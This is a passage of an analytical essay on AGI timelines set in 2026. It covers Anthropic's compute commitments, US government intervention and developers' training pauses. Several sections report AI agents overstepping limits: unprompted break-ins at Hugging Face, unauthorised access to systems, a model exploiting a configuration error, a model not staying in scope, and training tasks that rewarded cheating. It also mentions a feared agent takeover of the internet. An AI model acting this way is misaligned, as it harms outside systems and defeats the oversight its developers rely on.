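Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, describes both dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company must pay much of its computing bill whatever happens, while its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic also warns that without enough compute it may be unable to train competitive models, and that it is bidding against much richer companies. By the end of September it had committed about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial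 Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That total includes contracts it might be able to cancel, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts the part it must pay regardless of business conditions at $417 billion or more.

### Which companies could survive a delay

Suppose AI stopped improving and Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter 2026 level, about $68 billion a year. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites commitments of $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31 billion to Microsoft and up to $86 billion to two smaller suppliers. If Anthropic paid these evenly over the contracts, then with the SpaceX bill it would owe about $75 billion a year from 2027. Its other costs seem to be roughly $30 billion a year. It would lose about $37 billion a year, and the $132 billion it held in June would last about three and a half years.

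This calculation is rough, since real payments won't be even and some of those other costs are not cash. It mainly shows how much depends on SpaceX. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that the original version of that contract let either side leave with 90 days' notice. If the larger deal keeps that provision, Anthropic could cancel it in a downturn and come close to breaking even. But SpaceX could also take the chips back, perhaps just when AGI seemed near.

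If Anthropic's models stopped improving, its revenue might fall, because cheaper models would catch up and customers would have less reason to pay for Anthropic's. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, and prices are falling fast. Anthropic's business plan also depends on using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails.

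OpenAI looks more exposed. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a leaked financial statement showing that OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, with nearly half of that spending going to Microsoft. OpenAI's revenue has grown a great deal since then, but it plans to delay going public until 2027, so it will need investors to stay optimistic for longer.

Google can pay for AI research out of its other businesses, so a delay of several years should make it more likely to build AGI, and OpenAI and Anthropic less likely, even if its research is no better than theirs. But Google also owns part of Anthropic and expects to collect that $111 billion, so if Anthropic failed, Google would lose money just as its own AI investments were disappointing.

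If a laboratory went bankrupt, another company could buy its data centres and chips and hire its researchers within months. The bankruptcy would then affect who builds AGI more than when it is built, unless investors had given up on the whole field.

### Betting on another method

The financing problem is smaller for a company that thinks AGI needs new ideas. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta and founded AMI Labs because he doesn't think language models will reach human-level intelligence. The company works on world models, which learn, often from video, to predict what happens in their surroundings. If he's right, today's leaders have bought enormous numbers of chips for a method that won't reach AGI, and a smaller company can spend years on research while those leaders run out of money.

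Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's new company, has made a similar choice by spending on research rather than products. In 2016 Sutskever thought ideas mattered more than clusters, but by 2017 he thought the reverse. The company has raised billions of dollars but far less than OpenAI or Anthropic, so it can't win by having the most chips.

These companies have more time than Anthropic would have in a slump, because they spend less. But their investors will eventually want results, and without a product they have no revenue. A company that found the missing idea first could also lose its lead. Karpathy warned Musk in 2018 that a competitor could copy a published advance almost immediately and apply it at a larger scale. LeCun has long favoured open research, so Google might build AGI with a method from his laboratory. A small company would need to keep its discovery secret or find a partner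 with a great deal of compute.

### Whether the founders believe their own dates

Critics often accuse AI companies of predicting short timelines to raise money. The companies certainly have a motive, since Brockman found that people who accepted a date within ten years wanted to invest. Even some private documents were sales pitches, such as the 2017 memo that Sutskever sent to Musk, who was then OpenAI's main donor. It combined an early date for AGI with a list of things to buy.

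Other emails are harder to explain this way. In 2016 Musk, the donor, thought DeepMind might succeed soon, but Sutskever told him that key ideas were missing. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman objected that Musk's terms could give him absolute control over AGI. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they firmly committed to staying. If Sutskever and Brockman had thought AGI was only a slogan, they wouldn't have needed to risk Musk's money over who controlled it, though the dispute was also about shares and job titles.

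The best evidence comes from April 2018, after Musk had left the board, when his associate Shivon Zilis told him about a conversation with Altman. She said OpenAI's software for playing the video game Dota 2 had improved so sharply that staff worried AGI might come sooner than they had thought. Her account is second-hand, but it describes a private worry rather than a promise to an investor.

These emails are evidence about a few people between 2016 and 2018. For today's companies, the contracts are stronger evidence than speeches, because nobody would commit $417 billion to keep up a pretence. But the contracts don't prove that these companies believe in AGI, since enough demand for ordinary AI products could justify the same orders.

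Sincere people can also be wrong for reasons outsiders would miss. The Dota software learned by playing against copies of itself, and Brockman wrote in January 2018 that this kind of training was OpenAI's credible path. Today's leading systems came from language models, which Altman mentioned at the end of 2018 as one of several projects. OpenAI's leaders had inside knowledge and were right that compute was important, but the result that shortened their timelines came from a method that was not the main route to their later success.

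### How belief selects the builders

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to try to build it. Imagine 1,000 people who could each found an AI company, whose median estimates for AGI's arrival are spread evenly from 2030 to 2070. If only those with a median before 2035 go ahead, 125 people will found companies, and their average date will be mid-2032, compared with 2050 for the whole group. The founders will agree with one another because everyone who expected a later date stayed out, so their agreement is not new evidence about when AGI will arrive.

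Stix and colleagues found in 2025 that the heads of AI companies expected AGI between 2026 and 2030. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two prominent researchers who don't run such companies, had given ranges that together covered 2028–2043. The comparison is small, and company leaders may have shorter timelines because they see unreleased models. Their forecasts have also been more accurate than outsiders' over the past eighteen months. Forecasts from several chief executives who agree should carry less weight than several independent forecasts, but they should still carry some.

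Believing that AGI is near doesn't by itself lead someone to build it, since a person who also thinks it is dangerous might refuse to work on it. In his first email to Musk, Altman expressed two further beliefs that favor building it: AGI will be built regardless, and it matters who builds it first. Musk gave the same reasons for wanting to beat DeepMind, and Brockman and Sutskever later used them to argue against Musk. People who hold all these beliefs tend to start new companies when they lose confidence in the existing ones.

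If AGI arrives early, it will probably be built by people who expected it to, because they will have ordered the chips and hired the researchers. Those who had stayed solvent or bet on a slower method would have a better chance if it arrived late.

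## Government records: whether states step in as the date draws near

If AGI arrives within a few years, one of today's companies will probably build it, unless a government takes charge first. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that the US government would. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that around 2026 or 2027 people throughout Washington would be asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. Events up to December 2026 are enough to test the first prediction, but the second could still come true as late as the end of 2028.

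### Why Aschenbrenner expected a government project

Aschenbrenner didn't think officials would see AGI coming and plan for it. He compared the situation to early 2020, when New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows a few weeks before the country shut down. Congress then approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP. With AI, he expected each year's models to convince more scientists and executives that AGI was close, until officials believed it too. He thought a frightening event might speed this up, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated American laboratories.

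He argued that once officials believed AGI was near, they would not leave it to a start-up, because a lead of a few months could decide a war and no democracy lets a chief executive command its most powerful weapon. He also thought a private company probably couldn't protect its models from determined Chinese spying, and that this alone was almost enough to require a government project. Companies in a close race would also struggle to stop for three months to deal with a safety problem unless somebody coordinated them.

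The project he had in mind could be a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the companies that own the data centres, or a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing. Researchers would not have to become government employees. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

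All this depends on AGI looking close. Two months after Aschenbrenner's essay came out, Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) disputed the essay's 2027 date for AGI. If that date is wrong, a government project could still happen later for the reasons Aschenbrenner gives.

### The case that a project is not inevitable

*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that AGI is coming and that armies will need it, but does not accept that governments will therefore take it over. Electricity, steel, computing and the internet are also essential to every modern army, but private companies still produce most of them, and the government is a customer, often not the largest one.

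Governments can leave a general technology to private companies because they only have to keep the last steps of making a weapon secret. Someone who understands electricity still can't build a stealth bomber without the blueprints. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because a finished bomb has no other use. The disagreement over whether states will step in is therefore largely about whether AGI will be more like electricity or a bomb. If a model needs secret data and special software before an army can use it, the government can buy the model and keep the data and software secret.

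The reply's evidence is a 2024 software engineering test in which GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems, while the coding agent Devin, which adds extra software around a model, solved 14–23%. That evidence is outdated, because current models solve long problems on their own. They have also carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes. A stolen model would be much closer to a finished weapon today than in 2024, which supports Aschenbrenner's view. But the US government has so far mostly behaved as the reply predicted.

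### Recommendations and purchases, 2024 to mid-2026

The idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI reached Washington earlier than Aschenbrenner expected. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, agreed that American leadership in AGI was vital but thought the Apollo programme was a better model because it involved the whole of society. According to Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, the Energy Department also used social media to call for a "new Manhattan Project".

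In 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that applies AI to scientific research. His order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, begins by saying America is in a race for global dominance in AI. That language sounds like Aschenbrenner, but the programme mainly uses AI that companies have built. An opinion column, Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), says developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing to it. If that figure is right, it equals about three weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing.

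The government then became a larger customer. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In June, Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts set the period at 90 days. Thirty days is enough to test a finished model for dangerous abilities, but by then the company has already decided what to train and how.

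The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), from the same month, is the fullest public account of what the government wants. In it, Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models from several companies and avoid depending on any one company. Agencies may develop AI themselves if no commercial system meets their needs. He also ordered a plan for secure government computing facilities that could support "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", and a reserve of outside AI experts the government could call on.

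A government that wanted to train its own AGI would need such facilities and experts, so these orders could shorten its preparation. But the memorandum presents them as ways to use AI and never mentions AGI or a date for it. Its stated aim is a lasting advantage over every adversary, which would be worth having whether AGI was near or far off.

Trump also ordered a classified annex, so the public text may not be the whole policy. The government kept the original Manhattan Project secret even from the vice president. An AGI project of the size Berg and Ho imagine would be harder to hide, because chipmakers and electricity companies would notice an order for millions of chips and several gigawatts of power. A small research programme, however, could easily stay secret.

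### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government came closest to taking control of a company's AI in a dispute over its military use. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 24, 2026, officials gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. They threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to get the software without its consent, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

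Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War. According to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, governments have normally used it to redirect physical goods, including medical supplies during Covid, and have usually done so by making the work profitable. The Week's *Hegseth gives Anthropic ultimatum on guardrails* reports that experts on the act doubted it could make Anthropic drop its limits.

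On Friday the government carried out the other threat. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its work to another supplier, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

Anthropic sued, and two courts ruled differently. In August a judge in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for speaking publicly. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's ban by two votes to one, under a different law that applies even if the supplier has no bad intentions. The judges thought it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic has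 challenged that ruling, but the Pentagon has stopped using its products, a spokesperson told MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*).

In this dispute the government acted like an angry customer. It wanted to use an existing model on its own terms, and it turned to other suppliers when Anthropic refused. Its reported demands did not include a say in what Anthropic trained next. The Pentagon's case also didn't depend on AGI being near, since a model that refuses an order during a battle is a problem at any level of ability.

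The dispute may still have made officials want more control. Four months later, in NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system the military depends on, or change it substantially without the government's approval. The dispute also exposed a weakness in Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing. Military orders are a large part of Boeing's business, but Anthropic's revenue kept growing rapidly after it lost the Pentagon as a customer. A government that can't influence a company by buying from it has to use the law or offer something else the company needs, such as electricity.

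### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Aschenbrenner had expected frightening events, including one much like this, to draw the government in. Washington did respond, but by asking the companies to supervise themselves.

On September 29, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of this work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally enforceable, and the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended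 the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

That week Trump also ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". For now, the new term has the same legal definition as the old one, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. An American official who talks about super intelligence may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot. Aschenbrenner uses "superintelligence" for AI much smarter than any human, and an official who said it was arriving in that sense would be giving a very short timeline.

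The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, is meant to coordinate federal policy and recommend how to oversee AI, though its name suggests a government project. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and the other three leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It has 120 days, until February 1, 2027. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said that people want to know "the government is the cop on the beat" and that his priority is a system for companies to report incidents. He also said he didn't want to hold back development.

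In November the Justice Department added a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals. Attorney General Todd Blanche said when announcing it that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators" (quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). In other words, companies would keep building AI while the government protected and policed it.

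### How the forecast is doing

Aschenbrenner was right that AI would become a serious national security issue in Washington by 2026, and he foresaw the kind of incident that would alarm people. But he expected everyone to be asking whether to start a Manhattan Project, and the main argument in late 2026 is about whether to regulate the companies. When a spying scare involving Nvidia led to congressional hearings in December, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had an obligation to pass laws to protect the country, but she did not propose that the government build AI itself. Some people do want nationalisation, such as Ackerman (2026) in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, but he is a columnist.

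The forecast of a project by 2027 or 2028 could still come true. Early signs of one might include a large funding request to Congress or talks about merging laboratories. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of either.

One reason is that competition with China, which Aschenbrenner expected to persuade the government to take over, has had the opposite effect. Trump treats American companies as the way to win, so he resists anything that might slow them down, and he values what they do for the stock market, the Associated Press reports. A president might reason differently after concluding that the companies were losing, or after an incident that, unlike the July hack, killed people.

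Politicians who cite a near date have mostly asked for limits. In November, after Geoffrey Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, Representative Yassamin Ansari said the matter couldn't wait until 2027. She wanted to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Believing that AGI is near can lead officials to want nobody to build it, though Aschenbrenner assumed they would want to build it first.

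These politicians will have more power in January, when Democrats take over both houses of Congress. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes it normally needs in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin therefore expects more from measures both parties like, including tighter export controls and a requirement that companies protect their models from theft before they train stronger ones. The theft rule would address the security problem that Aschenbrenner thought only a government project could solve.

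### Forms of control and how long they take

Governments can exert some control over companies without taking them over. *Soft Nationalization*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that the US government will add one form of control after another as its security concerns grow, and will fully nationalise a laboratory only as a last resort. The events of 2026 fit this prediction well so far, though Washington has used only mild forms of control.

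| Form of control | What the government decides | Likely time to set up |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Nothing it can enforce | Weeks to months |
| Purchase contracts | How its own agencies use a model | Months |
| Laws on audits and incident reports | What companies must check and disclose | Months to years, depending on Congress |
| Compulsory orders | Which customers come first, and perhaps who gets access | Days to issue, months or years in court |
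| Development contract or joint venture | When training starts and stops, and who gets the model | Perhaps one to two years |
| Government laboratory | Everything, including the research | Several years |

Only the last two forms would normally make the project government-led. A government can also buy shares in a company. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) describes this as a step towards nationalisation. A small shareholding would give the government a share of the profits but no say over training.

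Most of the evidence on how long milder forms of state intervention take comes from 2026. The accord came less than three months after the Hugging Face attack. NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days to change how they buy AI. Hegseth's order to replace Anthropic allowed six months, and the order's legality was still in dispute in November.

How long a joint venture or a government laboratory would take is much less certain, because nobody has tried either for AGI. The atomic bomb took four years from the British report to the first test. A joint venture could be faster because the chips, data centres and staff already exist. But rival companies would have to agree on who runs it, and researchers might resign. Aschenbrenner himself thinks the government would need a couple of years to tighten security, prepare officials and get a merged laboratory working.

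Officials might also hesitate over whether to have one project or several. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear whether centralising would be good overall, and tentatively opposes it because a single project would concentrate too much power. Government contracts with separate companies would avoid the difficulties of a merger, but they wouldn't pool the country's chips.

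### More reason to act, less time to do it

A government has more reason to step in when AGI is near. It wouldn't spend hundreds of billions of dollars, or fight its own largest companies in court, over something that may not exist for thirty years. If AGI is two years away, a president can expect it to affect the next war or election. Scientists are also more likely to agree that AGI is possible when it is close, and Aschenbrenner points out that the Manhattan Project got going only after most of the relevant scientists believed a bomb was possible.

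But a near date also leaves a government less time to act. The chance that a joint venture comes too late is the chance that a company builds AGI before the government finishes setting it up. On Lifland and colleagues' timeline for automating white-collar work, a joint venture that started in December 2026 and took one year to set up would be too late about half the time. Ord gives only about a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, so on his timeline even a two-year setup would rarely be too late. A government that accepts Lifland's timeline therefore has more reason to step in than one that accepts Ord's, but is less likely to build AGI before a company does.

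In 2020, Congress found trillions of dollars for Covid relief within weeks, but much of it went out through existing tax offices and banks. No existing office could run several AI laboratories. The government would also have only the time between officials becoming convinced that AGI is near and its arrival. If AI starts to speed up AI research, that period could be shorter than for any earlier technology.

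A government could save time by taking over a company's project when it had almost succeeded. Aschenbrenner thinks that if a laboratory developed superintelligence tomorrow, the government would certainly step in. He considers this the worst way to intervene, because spies would probably have stolen the model already and nobody would have prepared. A late takeover would also make it harder to say who built AGI. The project would be government-led if the government arrived before the last training run and decided how to carry it out, but if it seized the finished model, a company would have built AGI and the government would only own it.

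If AGI arrives very soon, a company is more likely to build it, but might not keep control of it. If it takes somewhat longer, a government that became convinced in 2027 that AGI was near could have a working project by 2029 or 2030. This fits the forecasts in which government-led projects become more likely at later dates. Such projects might become less likely again if AGI takes decades, since leaders who had promised AGI and failed to deliver it would have to defend the project's budget to several presidents.

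### What China says it wants

Aschenbrenner also expected China to have started a formidable AGI effort by then, giving Washington another reason to act. China's published policy focuses more on using AI. In 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, set a goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, which leads the Communist Party, called for attention to the development of AGI and to preventing risks. Neither statement gave a date for AGI.

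The most specific targets are in the "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025. It calls for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets with models well behind the best American ones, if they are cheap and reliable. Running AI for a whole economy also uses chips that could otherwise go into a very large training run, and China's supply of chips is limited.

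This is reasonable evidence of China's priorities in 2025, but weaker evidence of what it would do if its leaders thought AGI was two years away. Public plans may leave out military programmes. The data centres and engineers that China needs for widespread use of AI would also help it race to AGI later. Beijing would probably face less trouble from courts than Washington did with Anthropic, so it might need less time to combine several companies into one project. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that whether and when either government takes full control will depend on how it perceives the risks and on sudden advances in AI.

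American perceptions of China may matter as much as China's actual plans. In NSPM-11, Trump told the intelligence agencies to prioritize foreign AI technology and policy. If they found a Chinese government project, the case for an American one would be much stronger. They could also be wrong, as the Americans were about Germany's atomic bomb program in 1942, and a mistaken report would give Washington the same reason to start.

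## Pauses: what happens to the date when a leading developer slows down

No government has yet forced a company to stop training its best models, but OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their own work in 2026. How much a pause like this delays AGI depends mainly on how far behind the nearest rival is, and on whether that rival pauses too.

### A model of a pause

Suppose the leading developer would build AGI at time $T$, and its nearest rival $L$ months later. If the leader stops for $m$ months and the rival carries on unchanged, AGI first arrives at

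$$\min(T+m,\; T+L) = T + \min(m, L).$$

The delay is the smaller of $m$ and $L$, and the rival becomes the builder if $m$ is larger than $L$. In a joint pause, $L$ is the lag of the first developer that doesn't take part. The joint pauses below include every American developer but no Chinese developers. Chinese models trail by seven months on average.

| Who pauses | Pause (months) | Lag of the nearest developer still working | Delay to AGI | Builder |
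|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 6 | 2 | 2 | The rival |
| The leader | 6 | 12 | 6 | The leader |
| All American developers | 6 | 7 | 6 | The leader |
| All American developers | 12 | 7 | 7 | A Chinese developer |

If every developer in the world paused for a year, AGI would come a year later and the builder would stay the same. If the leader pauses while others keep working, AGI is delayed by at most the leader's lead, $L$, and a pause longer than that lets another developer build it first.

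The model leaves out luck. Suppose three equal companies have the same hazard rate and one of them stops for six months. The simple formula gives no delay, because $L$ is zero. But the total hazard falls by a third for those six months, which delays AGI by about two months on average.

It also assumes that the rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader's. If a rival seven months behind gets half its progress from copying the leader, it would move at half speed during a pause and need fourteen months to catch up, so the leader could pause for twice as long. But a rival that wins the leader's customers during a pause could use the revenue to speed up.

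### What OpenAI stopped

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these measures to the break-in and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring.

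Smaller training runs continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run on August 28 but still held back some small experiments.

Safeguards added during a pause can keep slowing a developer after the pause ends, and a permanent one could delay it more than the pause itself. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the model use it covers. If all of OpenAI's work needed 20% more compute, and effective compute grew twelvefold a year, the company would be set back about four weeks. The actual setback should be smaller, because the monitoring covers only part of its work.

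The second pause began on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During that time, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

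OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A company loses sales when it cancels a release, but its research needn't slow, because it can keep training the next model.

### What Anthropic stopped

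Anthropic's first halt of the year came in April, before the summer's incidents, when it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month. These environments are the practice tasks and scoring rules from which its models learn. Staff had been creating them faster than they could check them, and some rewarded cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a review found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. That spring the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

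In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It then paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, even though it had frozen part of its training system for a month. Nobody knows how fast it would have improved them without the freeze, and fixing faulty tasks may even have helped.

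On November 30 Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its *alignment*, or how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

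This pause is also partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue, though dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. It still accepts that the company postponed something, because the October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume training.

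### How far the date moved

The best available estimate, from *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), is that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. Pretraining that starts in January instead of November can use six more weeks of improvements to the method, so it should produce a better model.

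Amodei has said that continued research will make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all. The two claims are compatible, because a pause could delay one model by weeks but delay AGI, which depends on many models and experiments, by days.

In the same forecasting model, Anthropic's other new rule has a larger effect. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making later ones more capable, though it can use it for safety research. If AI increasingly does the research, this wait recurs with each generation and slows AI's speedup of its own development. Lifland estimates that keeping the rule throughout that speedup would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

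Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates the corresponding delays at about two months and 3.5–5 months, assuming the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. These estimates are all medians of wide distributions, and they come from the same group whose forecast of 2027 is among the earliest. They suggest that the kind of work a company stops can matter more than how long it stops.

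### Whether rivals slowed down

Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which also relays a comment that Google isn't slowing down. Google must have begun work on these models before Anthropic announced its delay, so the releases don't show that Google sped up to take advantage of the delay. Anthropic also released new versions of two models on November 9.

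OpenAI replied to Amodei within hours with its own proposal. Altman and Brockman called for a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, to be raised as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had safeguards for one level of capability before moving to the next. But they did not say what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

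OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training in the summer after each discovered that its own models had broken into outside systems. One company may have followed the other's example, but similar models failing in similar ways would explain the timing just as well.

We can learn little from these pauses or the autumn ones about how rivals would respond to a long stop. OpenAI's two main pauses add up to 25 days, and a new model normally stays on top for about seven weeks, so a rival would hardly have had time to change its plans. We can't infer the effect from changes in the ranking during 2026 either, because the lead was already moving back and forth before anyone paused.

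### A commitment that depends on the lead

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic was concerned that one developer might stop to add safety measures while others carried on without them.

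In the pause model, this rule makes sense for a company that cares who builds AGI. A developer can stop for six months and still finish first if it is twelve months ahead, but not if it is two months ahead. But if every leading developer adopted the rule, none would be committed to pausing in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival close to AGI has a similar weakness.

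But the policy doesn't predict Anthropic's behaviour very well. Anthropic delayed pretraining in November even though, according to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that hasn't committed to pausing can still pause, but its rivals can't count on it to do so.

### The calls for more time

In July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which said that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). The wording leaves open whether to use that option now.

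In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6–12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. But he argued that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive could now greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

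He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He doesn't want development to stop completely. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, likewise argues that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than waiting for a fixed period.

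Altman agreed with Amodei almost at once, and Musk also supported him. Trump and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, were sceptical, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had on its own delayed a model for safety reasons, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

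An agreement between companies to slow down might break antitrust law, so OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. The companies may also have a financial reason to want a joint slowdown, since each better model costs more than the last. Critics quoted in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) fear that a slowdown would entrench the leaders just as others are trying to catch up.

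Whether a pause changes who leads depends on the rules. If only the leaders pause, everyone else gains on them. A law that holds back every company as it approaches the frontier would tend to keep the current leaders ahead, and heavy legal costs would hurt small companies most. Amodei wants the law to cover only developers at or near the frontier, but leaves a regulator to decide where that range begins.

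### Buying time or handing over the lead

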